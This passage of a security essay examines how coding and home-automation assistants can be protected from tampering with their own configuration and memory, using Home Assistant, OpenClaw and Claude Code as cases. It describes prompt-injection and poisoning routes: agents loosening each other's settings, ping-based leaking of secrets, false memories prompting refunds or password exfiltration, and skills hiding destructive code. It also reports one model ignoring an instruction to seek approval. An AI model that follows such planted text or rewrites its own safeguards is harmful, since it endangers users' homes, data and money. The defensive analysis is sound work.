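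A rare prompt that appears only for configuration changes and shows the exact change might therefore work better than the figures above suggest, but none of these studies tested one against an attacker. It would also have to stay rare, which is difficult if users see a prompt for every other action. AWS's 2026 fix for Kiro relies on such prompts, so it is safer than the 2025 fix but still leaves the decision to someone who may click "allow" out of habit.

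Approval prompts can also change configuration. Many offer a "don't ask again" option, which stores a new permission rule. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either chosen this option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. If a manipulated call produces a harmless-looking prompt and the user chooses "don't ask again", the attacker gains a lasting permission even if the assistant has no tool that writes settings. A cautious designer would limit how broad a rule one click can create.

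### Several agents on one machine

Another possible defense is to stop each assistant from writing to its own settings. This would have prevented most of the attacks in the table, but it doesn't protect a computer with several assistants. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) discusses Rehberger's finding that one coding agent can modify another's configuration. For example, hostile text may get Copilot to loosen Claude Code's settings, and Claude Code can then loosen Copilot's, without either assistant changing its own.

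The problem grows quickly with the number of agents. With *n* agents on a machine, there are *n*(*n* − 1) ways for one to write another's settings, so three agents have six and five have twenty. Every developer would have to keep a list of where all the other products store their configuration and update it whenever one of them changes, and Roo Code's developers had trouble keeping up with a single editor.

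In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91.1% of developers used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three, although some of these agents may have run on different machines or been limited to conversation. Embrace The Red notes that agents' configuration files are often in the same project folder, where any agent working on the project is likely to have write access.

The phrase "the system it runs on" in the principle must therefore include every other agent on the host. One harness would struggle to enforce this rule alone because it controls only its own tool calls. The operating system is better able to enforce it because it can deny all the agents write access to all the configuration files. Willison responded to the finding by saying that he should get into the habit of running his agents in a locked-down container. This helps most if each agent has its own container, because agents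 that share one can still write to each other's settings.

### The unrestricted shell

If an assistant has a shell that can run any command with the user's authority, it can edit any file the user can edit, including its own settings. Withholding a settings tool then achieves nothing, and a developer might reasonably ask why anyone would do it.

This objection is correct. Protected configuration assumes that the shell is confined, because an unconfined shell can change configuration, just as the file-writing tools in the table could. A designer who can't confine the shell should work on that first.

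In practice, many users barely confine the assistant's shell. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval. It counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% who allow interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it receives, so Anthropic considers these rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Claude Code's automated mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

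Restricting a shell by command name is also unreliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses but not for `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could use `ping` to leak secrets through the request that looks up the computer's address. BackSlash, a firm quoted by SecurityWeek, found at least four ways around Cursor's list of forbidden commands.

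A sandbox enforced by the operating system can let the shell write to the project folder while keeping the configuration files read-only, so it doesn't have to recognise dangerous commands. It must also cover any program that the shell starts and block any other route to the settings, such as a program that can change them through the harness. If some configuration files are inside the project folder, as they were for Copilot, the sandbox has to protect them separately.

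A settings tool becomes more useful to an attacker as the shell and other tools are more tightly confined. The harness carries out its own settings changes and normally runs outside the sandbox, so a manipulated call to the settings tool can do what a confined shell can't, including turning the sandbox off.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A user whose assistant can't reach a website or install a package may well want the assistant to adjust the sandbox. That would save time, but it would also give a manipulated assistant control over its own confinement.

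## Home Assistant, a system that withholds administrative tools

Home Assistant is open-source software for controlling lamps, heaters, locks and other devices of different brands from one place. Since June 2024, users have been able to let a language model operate those devices through the Assist API, which follows the principle of protected configuration. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, "No administrative tasks can be performed." The model can switch off a lamp, for example, but cannot change the rules by which the house runs. However, Home Assistant now also offers a much wider set of tools to outside assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, and new connections include it by default.

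### How the Assist API works

The Assist API is based on intents, which are named requests with a few parameters, such as "turn on" with the name of a lamp or a room. Home Assistant's own voice assistant already used intents, which cover controlling devices and answering questions about them. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* explains that the developers chose intents because they were the smallest of its existing interfaces and didn't include creating automations or managing devices. A small interface also confuses models less, especially small models. The developers were worried about models making things up, not about attackers, but the restriction also helps against attackers because a manipulated model can't use a tool that doesn't exist.

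Through this interface, the model can access only the entities that the user has exposed to it. An entity is one function of a device, such as a lamp's switch or a sensor's battery level. The list of exposed entities is configuration because it determines what the assistant may control. The Assist API has no tool for editing this list.

Users can extend the interface with scripts, which are series of actions they write in advance. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that an exposed script becomes a tool, with a description of when the model should call it. The model can fill in the script's fields but can't change its steps, so the access it gains depends on the script. The actions in Home Assistant's *List of available actions* range from turning on a light to restarting the system, so a user could expose a script that restarts it. A manipulated call could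 then cause a restart, but no other administrative action. A script that ran whatever action the model named in a field would remove this limit.

Each tool also has the four MCP annotations, and Home Assistant uses the least safe value for any that the developer leaves out. These defaults can affect which tools are available as well as how the model judges them, because an administrator can restrict Home Assistant's main MCP address to tools marked as changing nothing. If a developer forgets to label a tool, this restriction blocks it even if it is harmless. The opposite default would let through dangerous tools that the developer forgot to label, though either default lets through a tool falsely marked as changing nothing.

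Every separate interface except Assist requires an administrator's access token, which stops a guest with an ordinary account from connecting an assistant to the wider tools. Like MCP's own login checks, this requirement does not protect against prompt injection.

### Three requests

The interface was made for requests like "Turn off the lights." For Clubic's *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, published in October 2026, a journalist connected Claude to his home through the Assist address. At first Claude found no devices, because he hadn't exposed any. After he exposed three lamps in his office, Claude identified them and switched them off on request.

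Claude was less reliable about its own abilities. When asked to dim the lamps to 20%, it replied that it could only switch them on and off. The dimming tool existed but wasn't loaded in that session, and the same thing happened with a heater's thermostat. An assistant's statement that it can't do something is therefore poor evidence of what the system allows it to do, so a designer has to check the list of tools.

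A request like "Turn them off every night at eleven" needs a new automation rule. When the journalist asked for lights that come on at sunset, Claude couldn't add the rule itself, so it wrote the rule in YAML, the text format of Home Assistant's configuration files, for him to paste in. This is some extra work for users, but it lets them check the whole rule before it takes effect, which protects them only if they read it.

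A single delayed command is different, because the Assist API has timers. "Turn off the desktop in 2 minutes" should work, although *Anthropic (Claude) conversation agent*, a user's 2026 bug report, describes Claude refusing such requests because Anthropic's servers rejected the format of the timer tools. A timer with a command attached is a small scheduled task, so it also counts as configuration under the functional definition. But it runs once and can only do what the assistant could have done immediately. The delay matters mainly for devices such as locks, which an attacker might prefer to unlock in the middle of the night.

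To add a new lamp, someone has to connect it to Home Assistant and then expose it to the assistant. The Assist API offers no tool for either of these administrative steps. A tool that could expose a lamp on request could also expose the front door lock. In a 2024 version of the code, when the user had exposed nothing, Home Assistant instructed the model to tell anyone who wanted to control a device to expose it first. The assistant can thus explain what to do while the user makes the change.

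### The class called StatelessAssistAPI

In early 2025, the code that connected Home Assistant to MCP included a class named StatelessAssistAPI. The name refers to something other than the principle of stateless tools, so it isn't evidence that the project had adopted that principle.

The ordinary Assist API gave the model a list of the exposed devices and their current states, such as whether the office lamp was on. StatelessAssistAPI left out the states but kept the names, types, descriptions and rooms. According to a comment in Home Assistant's code, keeping the states up to date could put unnecessary load on the system, and a command such as "turn off" works whatever the current state is. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Server*, a documentation page from 2025, recommended StatelessAssistAPI because the states in the prompt would be wrong after any action. Both APIs provided the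 same tools, with the same effects on the house.

The current documentation no longer lists this option. It describes a tool, absent from the 2025 version, that fetches the state of the home when the model needs it. Home Assistant's November 2025 documentation also used the word "stateless" for the connection between the assistant and the server. Neither use means that a manipulated call has no lasting effect.

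The Assist tools are not a stateless set, because one call can switch on a lamp and a later call can read that it is on. An attacker could hardly fit an instruction into the state of a lamp, but a to-do list can hold whole sentences. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* includes a picture of Claude adding an item to such a list. If the assistant can read the list in a later session, the list can carry an instruction, as the note tool did in the boiler example. Users can also add memory deliberately. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* explains how to connect Assist to an outside server that lets it remember things between conversations or search the web.

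### Locks are devices

The Assist API gives access to devices but not to configuration, and a door lock counts as a device. The Clubic journalist exposed his garage lock to see what would happen. Claude had no tool made for locks, so it proposed sending the general "turn off" command and warned that this might not work. He agreed, and the door unlocked. The "turn on" command locked it again.

Claude hadn't bypassed any protection, since the journalist had exposed the lock on purpose. But the experiment shows a problem with approval prompts. If a user gets tired of approving "turn off" for lamps and allows that tool permanently, the permission may also cover the garage door. A harness can avoid this only by checking the device named in the arguments as well as the tool.

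The journalist had told Claude to ask him before every command, and it did. As he points out, an instruction to a model is not a technical restriction, and a few successful trials don't guarantee that it will always comply. He decided not to expose his front door until he had tested the system for some weeks.

Text from strangers can also reach an assistant that controls devices. In the same test, the journalist asked about the ideal bathroom temperature for a shower, and Claude looked up official recommendations on the web before adjusting the heating. A hostile page in those search results could have contained instructions to unlock the garage. Neither principle would have prevented this, because unlocking the garage would not have changed any configuration or required a tool to store anything.

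Google Home restricts assistants differently. It began letting outside assistants control devices in September 2026, but Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* reports that it blocks them from unlocking doors. A Home Assistant user can get a similar result by not exposing the lock, but has to account for any automations that involve it. If an existing automation unlocks the door when the porch light comes on, exposing the light also lets the assistant unlock the door.

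### The wider official tools

When Home Assistant announced the Assist API in May 2024, it invited developers to write other interfaces with "more advanced access". A June post on AI agents gave creating automations as an example. At the time, an assistant could use only one interface at a time. Users can now select several, and developers can add tools to an existing interface. Whether the documentation's promise about administrative tasks holds therefore depends partly on what else the user has installed.

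Home Assistant groups its tools for outside assistants into sets and offers them at several addresses. The Assist tools are now called "Device control", and a broader set is called "Home Assistant".

| Address | What the assistant can reach | Account needed |
|---|---|---|
| Device control | exposed entities only | any |
| Home Assistant | all entities, logs and history, and any action | administrator |
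| Main address, by default | every set of tools, including sets added later | administrator |
| Main address, read-only | tools marked as changing nothing | administrator by default |

Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the official notes, dates the current defaults to version 2026.10, released on 7 October. The developers wanted to make connecting an assistant easier, because users previously had to choose which tools to expose and then find the right address. Existing connections kept their old tool selection.

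Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison* said that Home Assistant's permissions still determine which devices an assistant can reach. According to the current documentation, the list of exposed entities limits only Device control. The wide set of tools can read every entity and perform any action, so leaving the garage lock off the list no longer protects it.

With the wide set, an assistant can turn off lights that the user never exposed and control a new lamp as soon as someone connects it. The documentation's description of the set doesn't mention creating automations or adding devices, so the other two requests may still need the user. But "any action" includes some configuration changes. For example, one action in Home Assistant's list changes a setting on an Abode home security system.

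An administrator who keeps the default also agrees in advance to any tools that future updates add. Version 2026.10, for example, added tools that can read and write values directly on a building's control network through KNX, a wiring standard for building controls. By contrast, openHAB, a comparable open-source project, has full access off by default, and its documentation advises turning it on only if you trust the assistant with that much power.

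A user who wants the original boundary can still get it by giving the assistant the Device control address and logging it in with an ordinary account. Under the default settings, every other MCP address rejects that account. Making the main address read-only protects less, because that setting doesn't apply to the separate addresses.

### Community-built servers

Volunteers have built their own MCP servers for people who want an assistant to manage the whole system. Clubic mentions ha-mcp, which is advertised as a way to create automations and scenes and change dashboards. homeassistant-ai's list of tools, *Tool Explorer*, also describes access to add-ons, including the configuration files of devices made with ESPHome. Those files determine what software the devices run. Coolver's *Home Assistant Vibecode MCP* offers a server that lets coding assistants create automations, modify configuration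 and deploy the changes.

With such a server, the assistant can carry out a request to do something "every night at eleven" without the user pasting anything. A manipulated call to the same tool could schedule the front door to unlock at that hour, and the rule would keep running after the user disconnected the assistant.

The projects' warnings deal mainly with who can connect. *Hass-MCP* warns that when its server is available over a network, anyone who can reach the port can call any tool, including those that unlock doors. The networked server also runs in a "stateless mode", which again refers to the connection. Guidance from these projects on prompt injection is hard to find, and Home Assistant's own instructions for connecting an assistant don't mention it.

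## What the two principles cost in usefulness

A Home Assistant user who keeps to the narrow interface has to paste in each new automation rule by hand. That is a small nuisance in a house with a few lamps, but this kind of limit matters more for an assistant that someone relies on all day. The two principles remove different functions, and researchers have measured the loss from statelessness far more often than the loss from protected configuration.

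### What an assistant can no longer do

| Lost function | Principle that removes it | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering preferences | stateless tools | the user repeats them, or writes them in a file that the assistant can only read |
| Resuming a long task in a new session | stateless tools | the user supplies a summary, or the assistant starts again |
| Cheap follow-up calls | stateless tools | the tool fetches or computes the same data again |
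| Installing software | protected configuration | the user installs it |
| Repairing a network setting | protected configuration | the assistant explains the repair and the user makes it |
| Scheduling a job | protected configuration | the assistant writes the schedule and the user enters it |
| Improving its own instructions | protected configuration | the assistant suggests a change and the user edits the file |

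In the last four rows, the assistant can still work out most of what needs to be done, but the user has to take the final step. A developer can do that in seconds, but someone who asked for help because they don't understand their router may not be able to do it at all. The people who most need an assistant therefore lose the most. None of the experiments below measured this loss for installing software, repairing a network or scheduling a job.

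In the first three rows, the drawback is repeated work and sometimes errors. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) gives examples of facts an agent may need from an earlier session, such as a customer's identifier, an agreed refund or the configuration fix from last week's incident. If the agent has no record of the refund and guesses the amount, it may pay the wrong amount. The usual memory tests have the agent answer questions about old conversations but don't check whether it then makes the right tool call.

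### What memory adds for users

The best evidence from real use comes from *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), a study in which 40 people described their day to a diary chatbot in 1,872 sessions over four months. The software randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory. The simplest was a summary of earlier conversations. The other six added earlier messages to that summary, up to the full history.

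On standard memory tests, accuracy rose from 19.7% with the summary alone to 70.1% with the full history. The users' average ratings barely changed, all staying within 0.06 standard deviations of the summary-only average, where one standard deviation is the typical spread of a single user's ratings. The full history required 22 times as many input tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and charge for text) and raised the average reply time from 1.9 to 3.3 seconds.

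One reason is that memory seldom mattered. Sumida and colleagues found 147 moments when the user or the chatbot referred to an earlier session, in about 3.5% of sessions. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, also used the history poorly. With the full history, it answered 78.8% of direct questions about the relevant facts correctly, but only 22.2% of its ordinary replies showed memory of the topic. Users rated sessions 0.56 standard deviations higher when a reply referred to something they had mentioned before. That result comes from 48 sessions, and better conversations may have led to both the references and the higher ratings.

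These findings suggest that a short summary is nearly as good as a complete record, at least for a diary. They don't show that users would be happy with no memory, because every session had the summary, which a strictly stateless assistant would also lose.

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory. It used 100 simulated users, each with three preferences about how an agent should reply, such as ending with a list of key points. Each user brought the agent 20 problems from each of five collections, one problem per session. Agents that kept notes on these preferences generally solved more problems in fewer turns, and users had to correct them less often. But the simulated users made no progress on a problem whenever a reply went against their preferences. Real people can learn from an answer in the wrong format, so the simulation probably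 exaggerates the value of memory.

Memory didn't help every model. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B solved slightly fewer problems with memory until the researchers trained it to write better notes. In a follow-up with 19 real people over three sessions, memory improved the collaboration, but participants noticed problems when the agent applied preferences from one kind of task to another.

Preferences therefore seem to be among the more valuable things to remember. Xu and colleagues also planted preferences to steer agents towards risky tools. But preferences are short and change slowly, so a user could write down the main ones in a few minutes.

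Few users seem to ask an assistant to save information when it does so automatically. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that 95.36% happened without a direct command from the user. An earlier study, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), found a share of 96%. If an assistant could save only what users explicitly asked it to, nearly all of these entries would disappear. It is unclear how much users would miss them, since neither figure measures how often an entry improved an answer.

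### OpenClaw with and without persistence

*OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (Roumeliotis and Sapkota, 2026) reports a more direct test of an agent that uses tools. The study ran OpenClaw on two small models that fit on a personal computer, with 15 tasks and three repetitions. In the stateless version, the test software erased the session files, the memory database and the agent's notes after every task. In the persistent version, the notes and the database accumulated, but each task still began with a new conversation. The counts below are calculated from the reported averages.

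| Model and tasks | Stateless | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all tasks | 41 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, tool tasks | 17 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, memory tasks | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, all tasks | 43 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, tool tasks | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, memory tasks | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

With persistence, each model succeeded in one more of its 45 attempts. That gain is well within the variation between repetitions, so it is weak evidence for Roumeliotis and Sapkota's conclusion that persistence measurably improves performance. Both models did slightly worse on the tool tasks with persistence, but that difference is also too small to mean much.

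The memory tasks have another problem. Three of the six depended on something the agent had been told earlier, so an agent with no memory should have failed them. Qwen failed only the one that asked for a project's alias and passed the other two every time. Gemma's total of 16 implies that it passed even the alias task once, although the researchers describe that failure as deterministic. Either the scoring accepted guesses or the reset didn't clear all of the agent's memory, so the test probably understates what an agent loses without memory.

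One tool task, writing a line that would schedule a job for nine o'clock every morning, is relevant to protected configuration. Both models could write the line without any tools, so an assistant that can't schedule jobs can still give the user the correct line to enter.

Small tests of memory are easy to misread. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a coding agent, also based on a small Gemma 4 model, that received a reminder of its last finding. With the reminder, the agent solved four more of the first 48 tasks, but on 50 new tasks it solved 18, compared with 23 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and rerunning the version without memory changed its score by 6.3 percentage points. The experiment could only have detected an effect of about 17 points or more.

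### Variables that last between calls

Some work needs memory for only a few minutes. An agent can save time by writing a short program that calls many tools at once and processes the results. If each program runs in a fresh sandbox, its variables are lost when it ends. In *I-PTC*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared this arrangement with a persistent one, in which later programs can use variables from earlier ones. They wrote 240 tasks involving simulated services such as calendars, maps and grocery deliveries, and tested ten models three times each.

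In one task, the user asks when four people are all free this week, then says one of them can't come and asks which additional times now work. An agent with persistent variables still has the calendars, but one with a fresh sandbox may have to fetch them again. Across 70 such two-part tasks, the second request took an average of 27 to 31 calls to the services with fresh sandboxes and 4 to 8 with I-PTC, depending on the model.

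The effect on success was less consistent. I-PTC raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 71.5% to 80.0% and made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better with fresh sandboxes (84.2% against 82.9%), and so did Claude Sonnet 4.6 (83.9% against 80.6%).

I-PTC also includes two features besides persistent variables. One lets the agent look up a tool's description when needed, so the harness doesn't have to send every description at the start. This requires no stored state. Mao and colleagues tested the features separately on two models, and these are the results for GPT-5.4 mini:

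| Version | Fresh sandbox | Persistent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 59.1% success, 72,000 tokens | 61.3% success, 129,000 tokens |
| With tool look-up | 65.8% success, 40,000 tokens | 68.1% success, 44,000 tokens |

Persistence by itself added 0.6 to 5.7 percentage points in eight such comparisons, and several of these gains were within the variation between runs. It didn't save tokens here, and the basic version used far more of them with persistent variables, probably because the agent worked in smaller steps and the harness resent the conversation at each one. The stateless look-up accounted for most of the savings. A designer who gives up persistent variables therefore loses many easy follow-up calls but only a little accuracy.

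Even this loss may be avoidable, because the variables lasted only for one task. A harness can keep them until the task ends and then discard them. This breaks strict statelessness but still prevents an attacker from using them to influence the next session.

I-PTC's other feature does last between sessions and is a mild form of an agent improving its own instructions. After every ten tasks, a model read the errors and added a sentence or two of advice to the tool descriptions. On the 100 single-request tasks with no simulated failures, these updates cut errors from about 181 to 94. The success rate was 80.3% with the advice and 81.8% without it, so the agent made fewer mistakes but didn't complete more tasks. Mao and colleagues warn that incorrect advice may persist and affect later work. If an attacker could influence an error message, they could use the advice to affect every later session.

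### The price of resending state

Fielding accepted repeated data as a drawback of statelessness on the web, and assistants face the same drawback. Suppose the state of a project takes up 2,000 tokens and the assistant makes 50 calls. Resending the state each time adds 2,000 × 50 = 100,000 input tokens. This is substantial, since agents with fresh sandboxes in the I-PTC tests averaged between 57,000 and 218,000 tokens per task, depending on the model.

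Caching can reduce the cost considerably. If a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, the first copy costs 2,000 tokens and each of the other 49 costs the equivalent of 200, for a total of 11,800. But caches generally work only while the beginning of the text stays the same. If the state changes with every call, the provider has to process it again, along with everything that comes after it.

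The estimate also assumes that the harness inserts the state. If the model has to write the state as an argument, the 100,000 tokens are output, which is usually slower and more expensive. If old copies then stay in the conversation, the model rereads one before the second call and 49 before the last, which adds 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 49) = 2,450,000 input tokens before caching. A harness can prevent this by deleting old copies. A handle would reduce the argument to a few tokens, but the tool would then have to store the state.

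### How strongly a record should steer the agent

An agent that loses track of its work may place the same order twice. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested ways to prevent this in simulated projects, such as buying equipment, where some steps depend on others. Over 44 turns, the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. The agent succeeded only if it carried out each eligible requested step exactly once and carried out no other steps.

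Zhang and colleagues gave the agent four levels of help: the conversation alone, an accurate checklist, an instruction each turn (such as "already done"), or the same instruction plus a gate that blocked any step the record ruled out. Each figure is the success rate over 128 ten-step projects with Qwen3-235B.

| Help from the record | Without extended thinking | With extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
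| Conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist shown | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% |
| Gate enforced | 98% | 95% |

A reliable record therefore helps a model a great deal if it acts without thinking first, but much less otherwise. Success also depends on how the agent receives the record. When the researchers replaced most of the conversation with entries retrieved from a memory store, the success rate fell to between 0% and 2%, mostly because the agent left out steps.

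Enforcement can also make things worse. On the PM-Bench benchmark, the agent has to notice when a cue in ordinary text means an intended action is due. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, succeeded 63% of the time with the conversation alone, 72% with the record shown and 55% with a gate that enforced another model call's judgement of what was due. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct. With Qwen3-235B, showing the record also did better than enforcing it (77% against 70% to 72%). In a test based on an airline's booking policy, however, enforcement raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54%. The results differ because a program can check whether a booking breaks a written rule more reliably than it can check whether a remark in conversation is a cue.

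These results support keeping some state, but in the harness. The gate's record advanced only when a step had verifiably run, and the agent had no tool for editing it. Like the record of past payments discussed earlier, it could only be used to refuse actions. But when the researchers corrupted the record at random, about two errors per project reduced the success rate from 98% to 41%. The study used simulated, cooperative users and didn't cover work that continues across sessions.

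### Better memory for long tasks

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks with several linked requests. In its example, a user books a hotel for $200 and later sees another for $160. An agent that forgot the $80 cancellation fee would wrongly conclude that switching saves money. FlowState stores requirements, decisions and evidence as separate linked items, shows the model a short index and lets it open the items it needs.

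Compared with giving the same model the entire history, this raised average success by 4.55 percentage points on one set of benchmarks, with 43.2% fewer tokens, and by 13.95 points on another, with 40.6% fewer. Success remained very low on two kinds of task included in the first average. It rose from 0% to 5.33% on shopping and from 0.37% to 0.74% on group travel.

FlowState shows that a well-organised memory can work better than a complete record and use fewer tokens. It doesn't measure how much usefulness an agent loses without memory, because the agent used for comparison could see the full history. Some other memory systems in the same tests did worse than the full history. On physics problems, Mem0 solved 35%, compared with 55% for the full history, though it used about a third of the tokens. A designer who adds state therefore accepts its security risk without being sure of a benefit.

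### What protecting OpenClaw's files blocked

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most directly relevant to both principles. It divides the files that OpenClaw keeps between sessions into three groups. A memory file stores facts and preferences. Identity files describe the agent, its owner and its operating rules. Skills are add-ons that give the agent new abilities and may include programs. OpenClaw loads these files at the start of every session, and the agent can update them as it works. Keeping and updating the files allows the agent to learn but violates both principles.

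The researchers connected OpenClaw to a real mailbox, a payment service in test mode and a computer's files. They first got the agent to accept a harmful change to one group of files. Then, usually in a new session, they sent a request that would cause harm if the agent relied on the change. In one case, they planted a false memory that the owner regularly refunds customers, then asked for "the usual refund pass". In another, they planted a false backup address in the owner's profile, so that a later backup request sent passwords to the attacker. In a third, the user installed a skill for looking up internet addresses that also contained hidden code that deleted the agent's workspace.

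There were 12 harmful outcomes and 88 test cases per model, repeated five times. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

| What was planted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| False memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Change to identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
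| Harmful skill | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The false-memory row combines two methods. In half of its cases, the false information was in the memory file, and in the other half it appeared only earlier in the same conversation. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful request 80% of the time when the information was in the file and 40% of the time when it was only in the conversation. This supports the argument that AI assistants trust text more when it is stored.

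Stronger models resisted harmful text in a skill's description, and these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 only 3.3% of the time. Attacks using hidden programs succeeded every time against the same model because it ran the programs without reading them. A better model therefore can't replace a ban on installing skills, even though the ban denies the assistant many possible abilities.

These figures are weak evidence of how often a stranger could plant such a change. The test software sent its requests through Telegram, a messaging service that an owner can use to talk to OpenClaw, so the agent had reason to treat them as the owner's.

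Wang and colleagues then tried to protect the memory and identity files. They also wrote a matching set of legitimate updates, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. The table gives the share of changes that the agent wrote to its files.

| Model | Harmful, unprotected | Harmful, protected | Legitimate, unprotected | Legitimate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
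| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |

On average, protection reduced harmful changes from 87.0% to 5.0% and legitimate ones from 100% to about 6%. The researchers conclude that protection effectively stops the agent from learning, and that current models can't reliably tell harmful changes from legitimate ones.

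The second conclusion goes further than the test supports. The protection was an instruction in one of the agent's own files to show the owner any lasting change and wait for approval before writing it. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would hold back every change, even if it could tell good ones from bad. The researchers checked the files after the first phase, so they seem to have counted legitimate updates still awaiting approval as blocked. In ordinary use, the owner could have approved them.

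The experiment therefore measures the loss of updates made without the user, which is almost total. It doesn't measure how many updates would survive if users answered the proposals, or how many harmful ones they would approve. It also tests an instruction to a model, and Sonnet 4.5 disobeyed it in about one in six harmful cases. Operating system file permissions would have stopped those writes too.

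A different defence, which left the agent free to learn, was a checklist that the agent loaded at the start of each session and went through before any consequential action. With Sonnet 4.5, it reduced the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5% and of identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%, but attacks through skills still succeeded 63.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often the checklist interrupted harmless tasks, so its effect on the agent's usefulness is unknown.

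### Whether restrictions drive users to riskier tools

A restriction could also leave users less secure, even if it makes the product itself safer. If an assistant refuses to schedule a job or remember a preference, the user may install another that does both with fewer safeguards.

The popularity of OpenClaw is some evidence that people want assistants with broad powers. Wang and colleagues put the number of installations at over 220,000, citing a report whose headline describes them as exposed to the internet. If the headline is right, many owners were careless about setting them up. But we can't tell from the number why people chose OpenClaw, or whether they had first tried something more restricted.

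Home Assistant is a closer example, because volunteers built servers with tools for administrative work that the original official interface left out. Many Claude Code users have likewise loosened the limits on the assistant's shell. Both cases show that some people will work around a restriction, but not how many would have accepted a looser one. To find out, a researcher would have to follow users before and after a product removed a function and record what they installed next.

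## Designs between refusal and free change

If a restriction drives users to riskier tools, a designer should restore as much function as is safe. Five designs do this. Two let an assistant keep some state, and the other three let it set a harmless value, read configuration, or propose a change for a person to make.

### State that the harness keeps

A harness can store an assistant's records and give the model only a handle, much as MCP servers now do with shopping baskets. To continue a half-finished tax return, the model passes the handle to a tool, and the harness returns the record if it belongs to the logged-in user. Users can then resume a long task in a new session, which strict statelessness prevents.

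*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that keeps much of its agents' state this way. Only the harness writes the log of an agent's past turns, and the agent can reach its log and its mail only through tools. When one agent sends a message to another, the model writes the text and the harness fills in the sender and the time. A manipulated model can therefore still put false claims in a message, but it can't make the message appear to come from someone else.

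An ownership check doesn't examine the contents of a record. If a hostile page got a sentence into the notes on the tax return, the harness will deliver that sentence to the right user next week. Recording where each entry came from lowers the risk. Storing only dates and amounts lowers it further, because they can't contain an instruction to email a stranger, though an attacker may still falsify an amount.

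### State that ends with the task

A harness can also give each task its own folder, variables and browser, and delete them all when the task ends. Follow-up calls still use few resources, as with the variables in the I-PTC tests, and an attacker's text can't reach the next task through that storage.

The user or ordinary code has to decide when a task is over, because a manipulated model could keep it open. An assistant that spends three weeks organising a house move effectively has a three-week memory.

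The result of the task usually has to be kept, and an attacker may have influenced it. When an L3M agent runs a program in a container, the program has no network access and can write only to one new output folder. That makes it clear which files came from the run, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust them.

Deleting state doesn't undo what a task did. L3M saves the old contents of a file before an agent's file tools change it, so the harness can go back to an earlier turn. Eisenach and colleagues point out that this can't recall a web request or anything else that has left the computer.

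### Tools that set one value

Some settings are harmless whatever value an attacker picks. For these, a designer can write a setter, a tool that changes one setting and accepts only values from a fixed list or range. A time-zone setter, for example, accepts a zone name only if it is on the official list. The model never directly accesses the file that contains the setting.

In the notation used earlier, a setter is safe if none of its values adds anything to *A*(*c*), the set of actions the assistant can take without approval. A setter also leaves an attacker very little room to store an instruction. A call that picks one of 400 time zones can store log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, or about one character of text.

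Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to reading. In their example, an agent sorts bug reports without reading them. A program passes each report to a second model that has no project files or network access, and reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". A hostile report can still cause a wrong answer, but it can pass on at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per question, apart from anything the timing of the reply reveals.

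Setters fail when a value matters more than the designer thought. Muting notifications is harmless until another developer delivers security warnings as notifications. A setter that accepts a file path or free text isn't narrow, as the PHP setting in Roo Code showed.

Writing a separate tool for every setting is also tedious. When there are hundreds of settings, developers may prefer one general tool and a list of settings it must not change, an approach OpenClaw's developers tried.

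### OpenClaw's list of forbidden settings

OpenClaw gave its agents a tool that could change the configuration of the gateway, the central program that runs them. Only the owner's sessions had the tool, but that restriction doesn't help when the owner's agent reads a hostile page.

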